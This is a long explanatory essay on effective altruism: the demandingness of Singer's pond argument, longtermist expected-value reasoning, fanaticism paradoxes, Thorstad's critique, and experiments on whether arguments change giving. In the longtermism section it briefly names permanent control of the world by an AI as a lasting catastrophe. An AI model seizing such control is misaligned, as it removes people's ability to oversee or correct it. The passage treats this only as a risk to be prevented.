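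Alterman began working 12 to 14 hours a day, including weekends. He stopped making art and calling his mother, gave up his hope of becoming a father, and judged colleagues who still cooked elaborate dinners. When he began to tire, he let himself watch films and dance again so that he could keep going, but while dancing he wondered how to do it usefully. These pleasures did not revive him, as Wolf might have expected. He spent most of 2018 to 2021 lying on mattresses, and at his worst he wanted to die. He resisted recovering because if he got better he would have to go back.

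This is one man's recollection, written for a contest that invited criticism of the movement. A reader pointed out that he also had a gut illness, and he replied that the burnout and depression had come roughly nine months before the illness. Several other readers describe similar collapses, though people who have burned out are especially likely to respond to an essay about burnout. One reader says the movement never seemed so severe.

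Julia Wise, who writes the blog Giving Gladly, changed course earlier. According to The Life You Can Save's *Giving Cheerfully*, she had always wanted to be a parent but decided against it because a child would take time and money that could do a lot of good elsewhere. The decision made her bitter, and she came to see the rest of her life "as more of an obligation than a joy". She and her partner then planned to have a child while still giving away almost half of their income, nearly five times the share set by the 10% Pledge.

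Singer's principle allows for rest, since someone who collapses after a few years will do less good than someone who paces himself. On that view, Alterman miscalculated, but he had already tried resting in order to work better, and it failed. He now thinks that music and friendship nourish only people who value them for their own sake. One reader suspects it is a trick to promise altruists that they will do more good this way, because anyone who truly values other things has to accept that they may do less.

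### How the movement sets a limit

Effective altruists have mostly avoided saying how much a person must give, and MacAskill's definition of effective altruism doesn't require any sacrifice. Berg (2023) sees an asymmetry between "effective" and "altruism", because effective altruists have long had a clear, non-arbitrary standard for where to give (wherever the money does the most good) but nothing as definite for how much. A co-founder of GiveWell goes further, saying on its blog that starting the organisation involved no sacrifice at all, because he and his colleague enjoyed the work more than finance and the pay cuts hardly changed how they lived.

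The conventional figure is 10% of income. Ruth would give $6,000, enough to save about one child a year. The case for 10% rests on what it is sensible to ask of people, not on any step of the pond argument. Singer discusses an old worry that if a moral code asks far too much, people will ignore all of it. If asking for half of people's income puts off more than four in five of those who would have given a tenth, asking for a tenth raises more money. Singer adds that people's willingness to give depends on what those around them do. Where giving 5% counts as very generous, giving half sounds absurd, so a norm of 10% might in time make larger gifts seem normal.

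As Singer says, this reasoning applies only to what we should require of others. Other people's refusal to give more would not justify Ruth in stopping at $6,000, unless her own example would discourage them from giving. One of Alterman's readers, who has taken the pledge, thinks visible self-sacrifice does discourage people. The same reader found even 10% hard to give while earning the minimum wage in Canada with a new baby, and would have liked to deduct the cost of basic needs first. A flat percentage is easy to remember, but it is a far greater sacrifice for that family than for a millionaire.

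Alterman's solution was to treat altruism as one aim among several. He imagined that the universe had declared him good whether or not he helped, and asked himself whether he would still want to rescue the drowning child. He decided he would, and 96% of the 697 people who answered a similar question in his Twitter poll said the same. He concluded that he had been using obligation to force himself to do what he already wanted to do. Without it, helping could be one of his aims, alongside love and dancing. The thought experiment works less well for Ruth, because someone who wants to pull a child out of a pond may not want to live on $20,000.

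Another reader raises a harder problem: some ways of helping do hundreds of times as much good as others, while a person's best possible friendships are probably not hundreds of times better than their ordinary ones. If people weigh all their aims on one scale, helping will therefore win nearly every time. Alterman's solution works only if some aims keep a share of his life however much good he could do by giving them up. He hopes that close communities can make such conflicts rarer. He also admits that he often can't hold on to his view when he meets extreme suffering, as when he saw a barefoot woman with an open wound on the Berlin subway.

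### Rejecting a premise because of its conclusion

Ruth may find every premise of the pond argument plausible and still be unable to believe that it is wrong to buy a coat. If the argument is valid, she has to reject a premise or accept the conclusion, but its validity does not determine which. Her doubts about the premises must add up to at least her doubt about the conclusion. So if she is 95% sure that buying the coat is not wrong, her doubts about the four premises must total at least 95 percentage points. She can hardly doubt that a child's death is very bad or that nets prevent some deaths, so most of her doubt will fall on the principle that she ought to prevent such a death.

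Philosophers reason this way too. Case, in *Rethinking Demandingness*, quotes Murphy's remark that a principle which demands so much "just couldn't be right". Singer does not accept this as an argument. He says that how people ordinarily judge has nothing to do with whether his conclusion is sound, and that the conclusion stands until someone rejects the principle or finds a fault in the reasoning. But Singer also uses an ordinary judgement, about the pond, to win support for the principle. If that judgement counts as evidence, people's judgement about the coat should count too, unless something is wrong with that judgement.

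Braddock (2013), in *Defusing the demandingness objection*, argues that our intuitions about demandingness are unreliable because of what causes them. Self-interest is an obvious possible cause. People who think they may buy the coat usually want to buy coats, whereas agreeing to rescue an imaginary child requires no sacrifice. Self-interest explains less well why people refuse to condemn Tubman, though it may also play a part there, since a standard that she failed would condemn the rest of us too.

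In other matters, we don't usually treat how much a conclusion demands of us as evidence against it. A surveyor who says that a new roof will cost $30,000 is no more likely to be wrong because the owner can't afford it. Carlsmith draws a similar contrast in *Care and demandingness*, and argues that the more morality resembles caring about things in general, the less reason we have to think it is guaranteed never to demand too much. But a homeowner who believes the surveyor can still decide to live with the leak. Similarly, how much Ruth would have to give up to save children is not evidence that they matter less than she thought, but she may realize that she is not willing to do as much for them as she supposed.

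Reflection can therefore limit a concern as well as enlarge it, depending on which judgements a person is least willing to give up. Someone who is sure about the pond and unsure about the coat may end up living in a shared flat on $20,000. Someone who is surer about the coat will weaken the principle, and may go back to giving occasionally. In 2013 Alterman found the logic unstoppable, but some years later he rejected the obligation it rested on. In the meantime he had learned how living by the conclusion affected him, though he had learned nothing new about malaria.

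## How did future people come to outweigh the living, and is the reasoning fanatical?

So far, Ruth has only saved children who are already alive. Singer argued that a child's physical distance from us makes no moral difference, and longtermists think the same about distance in time. If a company buries drums of poison that start to leak in 200 years, the deaths will be just as bad even though the victims haven't been born yet. If future people count as much as living ones, Daniel's multiplication applies to them too, and there may be enough of them to outweigh everyone alive now.

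In *The case for strong longtermism*, the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that in the most important decisions people face today, such as where to give money and which career to choose, any option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future. They also claim that such an option does much more good in the far future, which they define as starting about 100 years from now, than it does before then. They compare options by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. By that measure, a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people is as good as saving ten for certain.

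### How many people may live

A typical mammal species lasts between half a million and six million years. If humanity lasts another million years and ten billion people live in each century, 100 trillion people are still to come, or about 12,000 for each person alive today.

Greaves and MacAskill regard that figure as very cautious. Earth will stay habitable for about another billion years, and people might settle other planets or create conscious digital minds. In their largest scenario, where digital minds fill the Milky Way, the number of future lives is 1 followed by 45 zeros. Such scenarios can be very unlikely and still dominate the calculation. Even a 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the galaxy adds far more to the expected number of future lives than any future on Earth could. A 50% chance that nobody lives after us has much less effect, since it only halves the expected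 number.

"The Case for Strong Longtermism" uses three estimates of the expected number of future lives. The main one is a trillion trillion, and the low one is a million trillion. The restricted estimate, 100 trillion, is for readers who give no weight to space settlement or digital minds. These are averages weighted by probability, not predictions, so someone could accept the main estimate and still think humanity will most likely die out on Earth.

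### A billion dollars for nets or for safer AI

Most of what we do today will have no predictable effect in a thousand years, so Greaves and MacAskill look for changes that would last. Extinction is the clearest example, because it is permanent. Another is permanent control of the world by an AI, or by a dictator who uses AI to crush every rebellion and then hands power to an AI successor.

Suppose a government has $1 billion to spend. Greaves and MacAskill assume that malaria nets save a life for about $4,000, so the money would save 250,000 people. For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance this century of a catastrophe as bad as extinction, well below the 1–10% that experts tend to give. They also assume that $1 billion of carefully targeted work would prevent one in 100 of those catastrophes, which lowers the risk by one in 100,000. With 100 trillion lives at stake, that is worth a billion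 lives, 4,000 times as many as the nets would save. But there is a 99,999 in 100,000 chance that the money spent on AI will not prevent a catastrophe, and 250,000 people whom the nets would have saved will have died of malaria.

Greaves and MacAskill make similar calculations for other risks. The table shows how many lives $100 would save or add on average, depending on how many future lives we expect.

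| Use of $100 | 100 trillion future lives | A million trillion | A trillion trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets (near-term benefit only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Strengthening healthcare against pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety and policy | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

On the restricted estimate, bed nets do far better than asteroid detection and slightly better than pandemic work, so the case for the far future rests on AI. Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence there, but their guesses could be much too optimistic without changing the result. Nets would match AI work only if $1 billion prevented one AI catastrophe in 400,000 instead of one in 100. An extra $1 billion probably achieves less now than in 2021, when the only major foundation focused on AI risk spent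 under $30 million a year on it, but it is hard to believe that it achieves 4,000 times less.

Ruth's $5,500 would save one child if she spent it on nets. If she spent it on AI instead, it would save 5,500 lives in expectation, even on the restricted estimate, but her chance of making the difference would be about one in 18 billion. If she follows expected value, she will stop buying nets, and future people will take priority over the child, just as the child took priority over Daniel's birds.

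### Is it bad never to be born?

Ruth may answer that the child would lose her life, whereas people who are never born lose nothing. Philosophers call this view person-affecting. It holds that extinction is terrible for the people it kills, but that the absence of later generations harms nobody. Ruth can still object to the buried poison, because the people it kills will have been born.

Greaves and MacAskill concede that the case for preventing extinction may fail on this view. They think the case for AI work holds, because a world controlled by an AI might still contain enormous numbers of minds, whose lives could go well or badly. But many of those minds would probably be digital, so this answer depends partly on whether digital minds can be conscious.

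Their argument also fails if a person's welfare counts for less merely because it comes later. At a discount of 1% a year, a life in 1,000 years counts for about 1/21,000 as much as a life today. Almost all moral philosophers reject such a discount, as did 38% of the economists in a survey of specialists. The chance that humanity will not survive to enjoy a benefit is a better reason to discount it, and that chance matters a great deal.

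Even if helping the far future does the most good, Ruth may have no duty to do it. Greaves and MacAskill think she does have that duty when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor and helping breaks no serious moral rule. Redirecting a donation she was going to make anyway easily meets those conditions. They deny that the same reasoning would justify atrocities, and point out that France could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror.

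### A thousand good trades

Ruth may think it mad to let a child die for one chance in 18 billion. Philosophers call the general willingness to take such gambles fanaticism. The term refers to a view about which gambles are better, not to zeal or to rule-breaking like Bankman-Fried's.

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) defines fanaticism as the claim that, for any probability *p* above zero, however tiny, and any finite value *v*, there is some finite value *V* so large that getting *V* with probability *p*, and nothing otherwise, is better than getting *v* for certain.

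This follows from expected value if value has no upper limit, because we can always choose a *V* larger than *v* divided by *p*. For example, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion people is worth a million lives in expectation, so it beats saving 1,000 people for certain. Anyone who dislikes that result can give up expected value, but another argument leads to the same result.

Suppose Ruth holds a ticket that will save one life for certain. A dealer offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99% chance of saving ten, and she would be foolish to refuse. He then offers 100 lives at 99% of that chance, and so on. Each trade multiplies the lives by ten and reduces her remaining chance by a hundredth. After 69 trades her chance is about 50%, and after 459 it is about 1%. After 1,000 trades she has about a one in 23,000 chance of saving 10^1000 people. If every trade was an improvement,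 her last ticket is better than her first, although it will almost certainly save nobody. The same reasoning applies however many lives she starts with and however small her chance becomes, so accepting that every trade is an improvement leads to fanaticism.

In the real universe, the dealer would run out of lives to offer before Ruth's chance became tiny. Even the largest of Greaves and MacAskill's scenarios contains only enough lives for 45 trades, after which she would still have a 64% chance. To bring her chance close to zero with prizes that might exist, he would have to offer worse terms. If each trade halved her chance, 45 of them would leave her with one in 35 trillion, but she might well refuse to swap a certain rescue for a coin toss, even with ten lives at stake. The chain is therefore more useful for working out what her values imply in imaginary cases than for deciding where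 she should send $5,500.

### Reckless, timid or going in circles

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) prove in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that anyone who meets this dealer must accept at least one of three unwelcome conclusions. The first is recklessness, which means giving up any certain good for a tiny chance of a large enough one, and is nearly the same as fanaticism. The second is timidity, which means refusing to trade at some point, even though the next ticket is almost as likely to win and its prize can be as large as the dealer likes. Avoiding both requires denying that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

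Denying this principle would let Ruth think every ticket better than the one before and still prefer the first to the last. But if the dealer charged $1 for each trade, including the final trade back to the certain rescue, she would end up with her original ticket and $1,001 less. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to give up the principle, though they think it would be fair to doubt it somewhat more after seeing the alternatives.

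Recklessness has another problem besides the risk of saving nobody. Imagine a ticket with a one-half chance of saving two people, a quarter chance of saving four, an eighth chance of saving eight, and so on without end. Each possibility adds one to the expected number of lives saved, so the total is infinite. However many people Ruth's ticket saved, she would trade that result for a new ticket, so the ticket is better than every result it could produce. Beckstead and Thomas show that any reckless view, whether or not it uses expected value, leads to gambles like this unless it rejects an even more obvious principle, that one option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens.

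A reckless person will also give up any finite good for a tiny chance of an infinite one. Wilkinson imagines a donor with $2,000, which could either save someone from malaria for certain or pay for research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research might make it possible for infinitely many blissful minds to exist. A fanatic will fund it even if its chance of success is one in 10 to the power of 100. By the same reasoning, the positronium minds would outweigh all 100 trillion future people on Earth, just as those people outweighed the child.

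In practice, the possibility of infinite value may make less difference than this suggests. Beckstead and Thomas point out that helping humanity survive and flourish is probably also the best way to give it a chance of finding an infinite good, if there is one. But the reasons for doing so would become strange. For instance, the main reason not to smoke would be to live long enough for someone to discover how to give you infinite value, and avoiding lung cancer would matter much less. They also imagine descendants who could build a utopia but instead spend nearly everything on looking for an infinite good, because they can never be completely certain that it is impossible.

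### Why Wilkinson accepts fanaticism

Wilkinson agrees that fanaticism seems absurd, but doubts that our reactions to small probabilities are reliable. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These mistakes are a good reason to distrust a quick dismissal of long odds, but they are weaker evidence against someone who has understood the odds and still prefers to save the child.

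The philosopher Bradley Monton argues that expected value is a good policy only for people who can repeat their gambles many times, and we live only once. Wilkinson replies that how the world goes depends on countless people's decisions, and that if enough of them make fanatical choices, some will eventually succeed. But there may not be enough people for that. If ten billion people each took a separate one-in-a-trillion gamble, there would be only a 1% chance that any of them won. Donors who try to prevent human extinction also all depend on the same future, so their gambles aren't separate.

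Wilkinson's case rests more on what happens when the number of lives in each option is multiplied by the same amount than on the dealer's trades, which a stubborn person could refuse. Suppose Ruth thinks that a one-in-a-million chance of saving enough people is better than saving one person for certain, but that no number of people would make it better than saving 1,000 for certain. If we multiply the lives in the first comparison by 1,000 and her ranking stays the same, she must prefer the long shot to saving 1,000 people, which she has denied. If each life is worth the same however many others she saves, it is hard to see why her ranking should change.

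Ruth could be consistent by holding that a one-in-a-million chance of saving any number of people is never better than even the smallest certain good. But then there must be two probabilities between one in a million and certainty, as close together as we like, whose difference outweighs any number of lives. Wilkinson finds both positions harder to believe than fanaticism. Someone who doesn't think moral value adds up so neatly may find the first quite easy to accept.

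### Ceilings and cut-offs

Ruth could stop trading by holding that value has a ceiling, so that beyond some point even enormous numbers of extra lives hardly make the world better. But then what she should do now would depend on what happened long ago or far away. If wonderful lives in ancient Egypt or a distant galaxy had already brought the world close to its ceiling, rescuing hundreds of millions of people from extreme poverty would have trivial value. She could apply the ceiling only to the good she does herself, but, as with the oiled birds, that looks like concern for her own record.

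A ceiling also makes people extremely cautious. Beckstead and Thomas describe two bets on a coin. In the first, heads brings ten billion years of happy life and tails brings an hour of misery. The second multiplies the happy years by a 71-digit number and adds one second to the misery. If ten billion years is already close enough to the ceiling, the first bet is better.

Even someone who accepts all this may find that a ceiling doesn't help the child with malaria. The government was choosing between nets that would save 250,000 lives and AI work with a one-in-100,000 chance of saving the future. The AI work is better whenever the future is worth more than 25 billion lives, only about three times the number of people now alive. A ceiling could be far higher than that and still block the dealer's most extravagant offers.

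Ignoring very small probabilities is an older solution, which the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. Its results depend on how we divide up the possibilities. A treatment might have a 50% chance of giving a child ten more happy years, but those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a tiny probability, and if Ruth ignores each of them, the treatment is worthless. Beckstead and Thomas revise the rule so that it ignores only the unusually good and unusually bad extremes, and still uses those to break ties. But the revised rule still needs a cut-off. If the cut-off is one in 100,000, a chance just below it of saving any number of people is worth less than a chance just above it of saving one person.

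*Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a discussion forum post, defends the cut-off by discounting small changes in probability as well as small probabilities. That helps explain why each of the dealer's trades seems to involve almost no loss. But the losses add up, so Ruth still has to decide when to start counting them.

Applying a cut-off also leads to different answers for governments and donors. A cyclist who wears a helmet for 35 miles is guarding against a risk of death of about one in a million, and nobody thinks that is fanatical. The government's one-in-100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe is ten times larger. But $1 billion is about 180,000 gifts the size of Ruth's, each with a one-in-18-billion chance of preventing the catastrophe, and if every donor ignores a chance that small, nobody gives. Greaves and MacAskill admit that the case is less clear for individuals, though they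 tentatively trust the judgement about society more.

Even if Ruth is fairly sure that there is a ceiling, she may still end up with reckless preferences. Some philosophers treat uncertainty about morality like uncertainty about facts, and weigh each moral view by how likely it is to be right. Beckstead and Thomas show that, on a standard version of this approach, anyone who gives any weight at all to a view without a ceiling will have reckless preferences, because that view eventually outweighs the limited ones, however unlikely it seems. Ruth can avoid this by acting on whichever view she finds most likely, but then she ignores all the others.

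### Can anyone steer the far future?

Greaves and MacAskill raise an objection to their own view, that we may be missing something as important to future people as the scientific revolution was to us. In their example, a monk in 1300 who wanted to help the people of 2026 might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, and probably would not have thought of speeding up the scientific revolution. They reply that a person can allow for possibilities she hasn't thought of and still act on her best estimate, and that AI safety research is more likely to succeed than to do harm.

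The reply is more convincing for asteroids than for AI. A NASA survey that began in 1996 had found more than 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide by 2012, for $71 million. It is hard to see how finding them could make humanity less safe. AI safety research might make AI more useful and so speed up its development. But in Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $100 does the least good when spent on asteroid detection.

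If nothing we could do now would reliably help, they suggest paying for research into what would, or investing the money until a good opportunity appears. Anyone who rejects focusing on the far future on these grounds has to believe that no such opportunity exists or will turn up. But this argument gives Ruth a reason to wait and learn more, even though a child with malaria needs help now.

### Thorstad's corrections

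Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepts for the sake of argument that creating happy people is good and that we should judge actions by their consequences, but disputes longtermists' calculations. Thorstad argues that longtermists focus on total risk over all of history when we can affect only the next few centuries, ignore the other dangers that remain when we remove one, and confuse how many people could live with how many probably will.

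Even if the government's $1 billion prevents an AI catastrophe, the 100 trillion people will live only if humanity also survives the dangers of every later century. Many longtermists put the risk of existential catastrophe this century at 15–20%. If the risk stays at 20% per century, humanity can expect to last only about four more centuries, which means about 40 billion future lives instead of 100 trillion. On the earlier assumptions, AI work would then do at most about twice as much good as nets, not 4,000 times as much. Oddly, the more dangerous someone thinks later centuries will be, the less reason they have to prevent a catastrophe in this one.

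The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives, if humanity could otherwise last a billion years. Thorstad points out that this improvement is harder to achieve than it seems. Even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long would require humanity to keep its risk below about two in a million in each of ten million centuries, which nobody alive today can arrange.

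Thorstad also reworks a well-known estimate for a $250 billion programme to reduce the risk from pandemics by 1%. One version of the original estimate put the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life. If the programme lowers risk only in this century, and the total risk is 20% per century, the cost rises to $35,000 to $100,000. If the total risk is 1% per century, the cost is still $1,800 to $5,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health programmes.

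The population may also shrink long before anything destroys it. Women now have about 2.3 children on average, down from over five in 1965, and in most rich countries the average has been below two for decades. Thorstad cites a projection that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if the average settles at 1.66. That range includes 25 billion, the number at which nets and AI work do equal good on Greaves and MacAskill's cautious assumptions. If catastrophes are also likely, nets do more good.

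"Mistakes" may be too strong a word for some of this, since a model that assumes low risk in later centuries could be right. Many longtermists think we live in a time of perils, after which the risk will fall to almost nothing and stay there. Thorstad thinks this striking claim has too little support, but agrees that, if true, it would restore the enormous value of the future. Defenders reply that it needs only a modest chance of being right. A 1% chance that humanity becomes safe for the next million years gives a trillion expected lives, 25 times Thorstad's 40 billion.

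Whether the reply is fanatical depends on how small the chance of lasting safety is. Acting on a 1% chance is ordinary, since people insure their houses against smaller risks. But *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a forum post, mentions an estimate of 10 to the power of 52 future people. With that many lives at stake, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of lasting safety would outweigh everyone now alive, and anyone who relies on a chance that small has to defend betting on extreme long shots as well as on ordinary odds.

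Predictions of a shrinking population are easier to doubt. Demographers are fairly confident about this century, but they can say much less about fertility in the year 3000. Thorstad also notes that digital minds programmed to value expansion might multiply even though humans have chosen not to. Someone persuaded by this might put the safety of digital minds ahead of the welfare of future humans, just as others have put future humans ahead of the living.

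Even if the case for longtermism succeeds, it may not justify much spending. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, argue that the standard arguments establish a minimal form of the view but not a more expansive one. Greaves and MacAskill claim only that the world now does too little for the far future. They aren't sure whether more spending on it would still be best if the world already devoted 10% of its income to the most valuable longtermist work.

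### When the danger is near

Someone can reject every step of this and still work on AI risk, because they think a catastrophe is likely enough and close enough to threaten the people they know. Suppose the chance is 5%, which Greaves and MacAskill report as the median answer in a survey of 352 AI researchers, and that the catastrophe would come soon and kill all of the roughly eight billion people now alive. If $1 billion cut that chance by a hundredth, to 4.95%, it would save four million lives in expectation, counting only people alive today. That is 16 times as many as the same money would save if spent on nets.

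A 5% risk is not tiny, and people wear bicycle helmets for a much smaller chance of benefit than the one-in-2,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. The weak point is again the guess about what the money achieves. Nets would do as much good if $1 billion prevented only one catastrophe in 1,600. The timing also matters, because most of today's adults would already be dead if the disaster came in 90 years.

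Many people in the field reason this way. The staff of 80,000 Hours also had the near future in mind when they turned to AI. A programmer may leave a bank to work on AI safety because an argument convinced her that people in the year 3000 matter as much as her daughter does, or because she fears that AI could kill her daughter, a motive that doesn't depend on any argument about future people.

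## Did argument change people, or find those who already cared?

A programmer who leaves a bank to work on AI safety may say that an argument changed her mind, but her account alone is not enough to show whether it did. Experiments that randomly assign people to read an argument can give better evidence, but so far they have mostly measured small choices, such as how people split a $10 bonus or what students buy for lunch.

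### Ten dollars and a physics textbook

Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, tried several times to write an argument that would make people give more, and failed. In one experiment, online participants read a short text and then learned that they had a 10% chance of winning $10 and could promise any part of it to charity. Those who read a passage from a middle school physics textbook promised about $4 on average, as did those who read a version of Singer's argument. Another group read about Mamtha, a girl whose family a charity had helped free from slavery in a sand mine, and promised about $1 more. Adding the argument to her story made no detectable difference. *Engaging Charitable Giving* (Schwitzgebel, McVey and May, 2022) reports four such experiments. People tended to give more after reading any of the stories, but only after some of the arguments.

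The arguments may just have been badly written. Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, who directs a moral psychology laboratory at Harvard, offered $1,000 for a better one, with half going to a charity of the winner's choice. Entries had to be fairly dry, without stories or vivid descriptions. About 2,500 people each read one of 20 promising entries, and the five that did best went into a final round against a school science text. Schwitzgebel reports in Nautilus that readers of the science text promised $2.58 on average, while readers of the five arguments promised averages of $3.32 to $3.98.

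Singer and the philosopher Matthew Lindauer wrote the winning entry. It says that a $25 donation can prevent one person from going blind from trachoma, an infection that slowly blinds children. It adds that most parents would pay $25,000 or more to save their own child's sight if they could afford it, and that the suffering of a child in a poor country must matter more than a thousandth as much. A reader needs very little concern for strangers to reach the conclusion, since even a mother who cares 900 times as much about her own child as about someone else's should give the $25.

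Readers of the other four arguments also gave more than readers of the science text, a physics passage, but they were not significantly more likely to say that what they read had persuaded them. The reasoning may have had little effect on their donations. The physics passage does not mention blind or hungry children, and any text that does might raise donations, even without making an argument.

Schwitzgebel, Cushman, Kirstan Brodie and Jason Nemirow then tested all 90 entries on 8,982 people. In *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving*, they report that arguments did better if they mentioned children, said what a donation would achieve or stressed how much good a small sum could do. In Schwitzgebel's preliminary figures, published in *What Types of Argument Convince People to Donate to Charity?* (2024), the average donation was $3.76 for arguments that mentioned children and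 $3.26 for the rest. Entries that answered objections did slightly worse than those that didn't ($3.29 against $3.45), which is odd if readers were weighing reasons.

On the other hand, six entries started from a nearby case and pointed out that distant people are similar in the ways that matter, as Singer does in moving from the pond to Bengal. They averaged $3.85, against $3.38 for the others. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a single feature, because the writers chose which features to combine.

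The best of the 90 arguments averaged $4.88 in donations, though only about 100 people read it, so luck probably raised that figure. It combines the pond, an evolutionary explanation of why we feel less for strangers, and the claim that a $5 mosquito net can save a life. At $5,500 per life saved, only about one $5 net in 1,100 saves a life. The argument therefore made the price of saving a life look about a thousand times too low, which may have persuaded some readers.

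### A photograph, a duty and some numbers

Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020) gave the pond argument a harder test in *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*. They offered 975 Americans a chance of winning $100 and asked how much of it they would give to help children in poverty, so even people who saw no appeal had such children in mind. Those who saw no appeal promised $35.66 on average, compared with $41.83 for those who read the pond argument and $45.51 for those who saw a picture of Aisha, a child in Chad. The difference between the argument and the picture was small enough to be due to chance.

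The argument about duty raised the amount people promised by about $6. This effect was only just statistically significant, on a test that looked only for an increase. Readers of the argument reported no more sympathy for poor children, and no stronger sense of moral responsibility towards them, than people who had read nothing. The increase still counts as amplification, but it is hard to attribute it to reflection on a principle.

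Vieira, Wiegmann and Horvath (2025), in *Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving*, found that a Singer-style argument raised donations to a cash transfer charity, and that a recipient's own story raised them more. A plain report of the programme's results did at least as well as the argument. They then changed the numbers in that report so that some people read about a highly effective programme and others about one that barely worked, but both groups gave about the same amount. Anyone who reasoned as effective altruists do would have given far more to the highly effective programme.

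*Meta-analyses on charitable giving clarify evidence for empathic and effective altruism* (Hornsey, Spence and Chapman, 2026) pooled earlier studies and found a similar gap. People who believe a charity is effective tend to give it more, with a correlation of 0.42, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. But when experimenters varied how effective the charity seemed, the correlation was only 0.03. Hornsey and colleagues conclude that people may see themselves as effective altruists but give like empathic ones. Some donors probably choose a charity because they like it and then assume it works.

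### Lunch after an ethics class

People can easily give away a bonus that they have a one-in-ten chance of winning. Lunch is a better test because people choose it every day, often by habit. Schwitzgebel, Singer and the philosopher Bradford Cokelet assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of charitable giving. Both groups read an article, could watch a video, and spent 50 minutes in a discussion class. The researchers then obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 students.

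According to *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, the share of purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who had studied the ethics of eating meat, and stayed at 52% among the others. These figures exclude purchases under $4.99, which were mostly snacks. A student buying a sandwich a week later was probably not trying to please a researcher, so purchase records are better evidence than a questionnaire.

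The optional video contained footage from factory farms, which might have caused the whole effect. When Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer repeated the study in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023), they therefore showed the video in only about half of the discussion classes. The share of larger purchases containing meat fell from 51% to 37% among students who saw it, and from 50% to 47% among those who didn't, a drop that could easily be chance. When snacks and drinks are included, the share in the group without the video fell from 30% to 25%, which was barely significant. Schwitzgebel and colleagues take this as a sign that reading and discussion are enough without the video. They may be right, but the evidence is thin, since it comes from the receipts of only 113 students across both groups.

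Students' opinions changed more than their food purchases. Before the classes, 37% agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, and afterwards 54% did, with or without the film. Yet 35% of the larger purchases by students who agreed contained meat, compared with 50% for students who did not agree. The researchers searched the receipts for students who had clearly become vegetarian and could not confidently identify any.

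The change may not last either. In a study that the 2023 paper describes, Jalil and colleagues taught economics students about the health benefits and climate effects of eating less meat. The share of the students' meals containing meat fell from about 58% to 54%, then gradually returned to roughly its old level by the end of the academic year.

### Changing a judgement without changing a life

People also change their judgements about the far future easily. Schubert, Caviola and Faber asked people in 2019 to compare a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity with one that kills everybody. Most did not share the longtermist view that extinction is uniquely bad. More did when prompted to consider the long-term consequences, and more still when extinction would mean losing a very good future. So a sentence or two can bring many people closer to a longtermist judgement. The meat studies are a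 reason to doubt that they would then give money to prevent extinction.

Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared ethics professors with other professors on charitable giving, organ donation, answering students' emails and keeping in touch with their mothers, and found that the ethicists behaved no better. This doesn't rule out that arguments change some people, because ethicists study arguments on every side and may be drawn to the subject by its puzzles. But it makes it unlikely that exposure to moral arguments is enough on its own to change how people behave.

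People may learn some things from experience that they don't learn from arguments. In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025) gave participants 13 realistic dilemmas in which a moral rule favored one choice and cost–benefit reasoning favored the other. After each choice, participants read what happened next. When cost–benefit reasoning always turned out well, the share who chose that way rose from 52% on the first dilemma to 68% on the last. When following the rule always turned out well, the share fell from 56% to 44%. The effect carried over to real donations. Nobody had argued with the participants, and most did not seem to notice the pattern they were learning from. A donor who sees that her malaria nets worked might become more of a consequentialist in the same way.

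### The few who respond strongly

All these experiments measure average effects, and a small average effect doesn't rule out a very large effect on the few people who become effective altruists. An argument could be responsible for all of Giving What We Can's roughly 11,000 lifetime pledges and still leave almost everybody who hears it unmoved. Suppose it led one reader in a thousand to give away a tenth of their income for life. Lindauer and colleagues had about 200 people in each group, so the group that read the pond argument would most likely have included nobody who responded that way.

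A survey of students at New York University suggests who those few might be. Of the students surveyed, 8.8% were extremely sympathetic to effective altruism, but only 14.5% of that group already knew of it. The rest cannot have learned their sympathy from the movement's members. Some combination of temperament, upbringing and earlier reading had prepared them to like the idea as soon as they met it.

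But students can sympathize with effective altruism without acting on it, and the movement would be far larger if one student in eleven acted. The survey also can't show that the 75 sympathetic students already cared a great deal about strangers. One student might find the idea appealing because she already sends half her wages to refugees, and another because she likes quantitative methods, though she has never given to charity. Only the first would be evidence that argument finds people who already care.

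### Effective altruists and organ donors

*Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026) compares 119 effective altruists with 65 people who had given an organ, nearly always a kidney, to a stranger, and with 176 ordinary people of similar backgrounds. *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes the moral views of the same three groups.

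| | Effective altruists | Organ donors | Ordinary people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 119 | 65 | 176 |
| Share of income donated | 15.6% | 10.5% | 3.7% |
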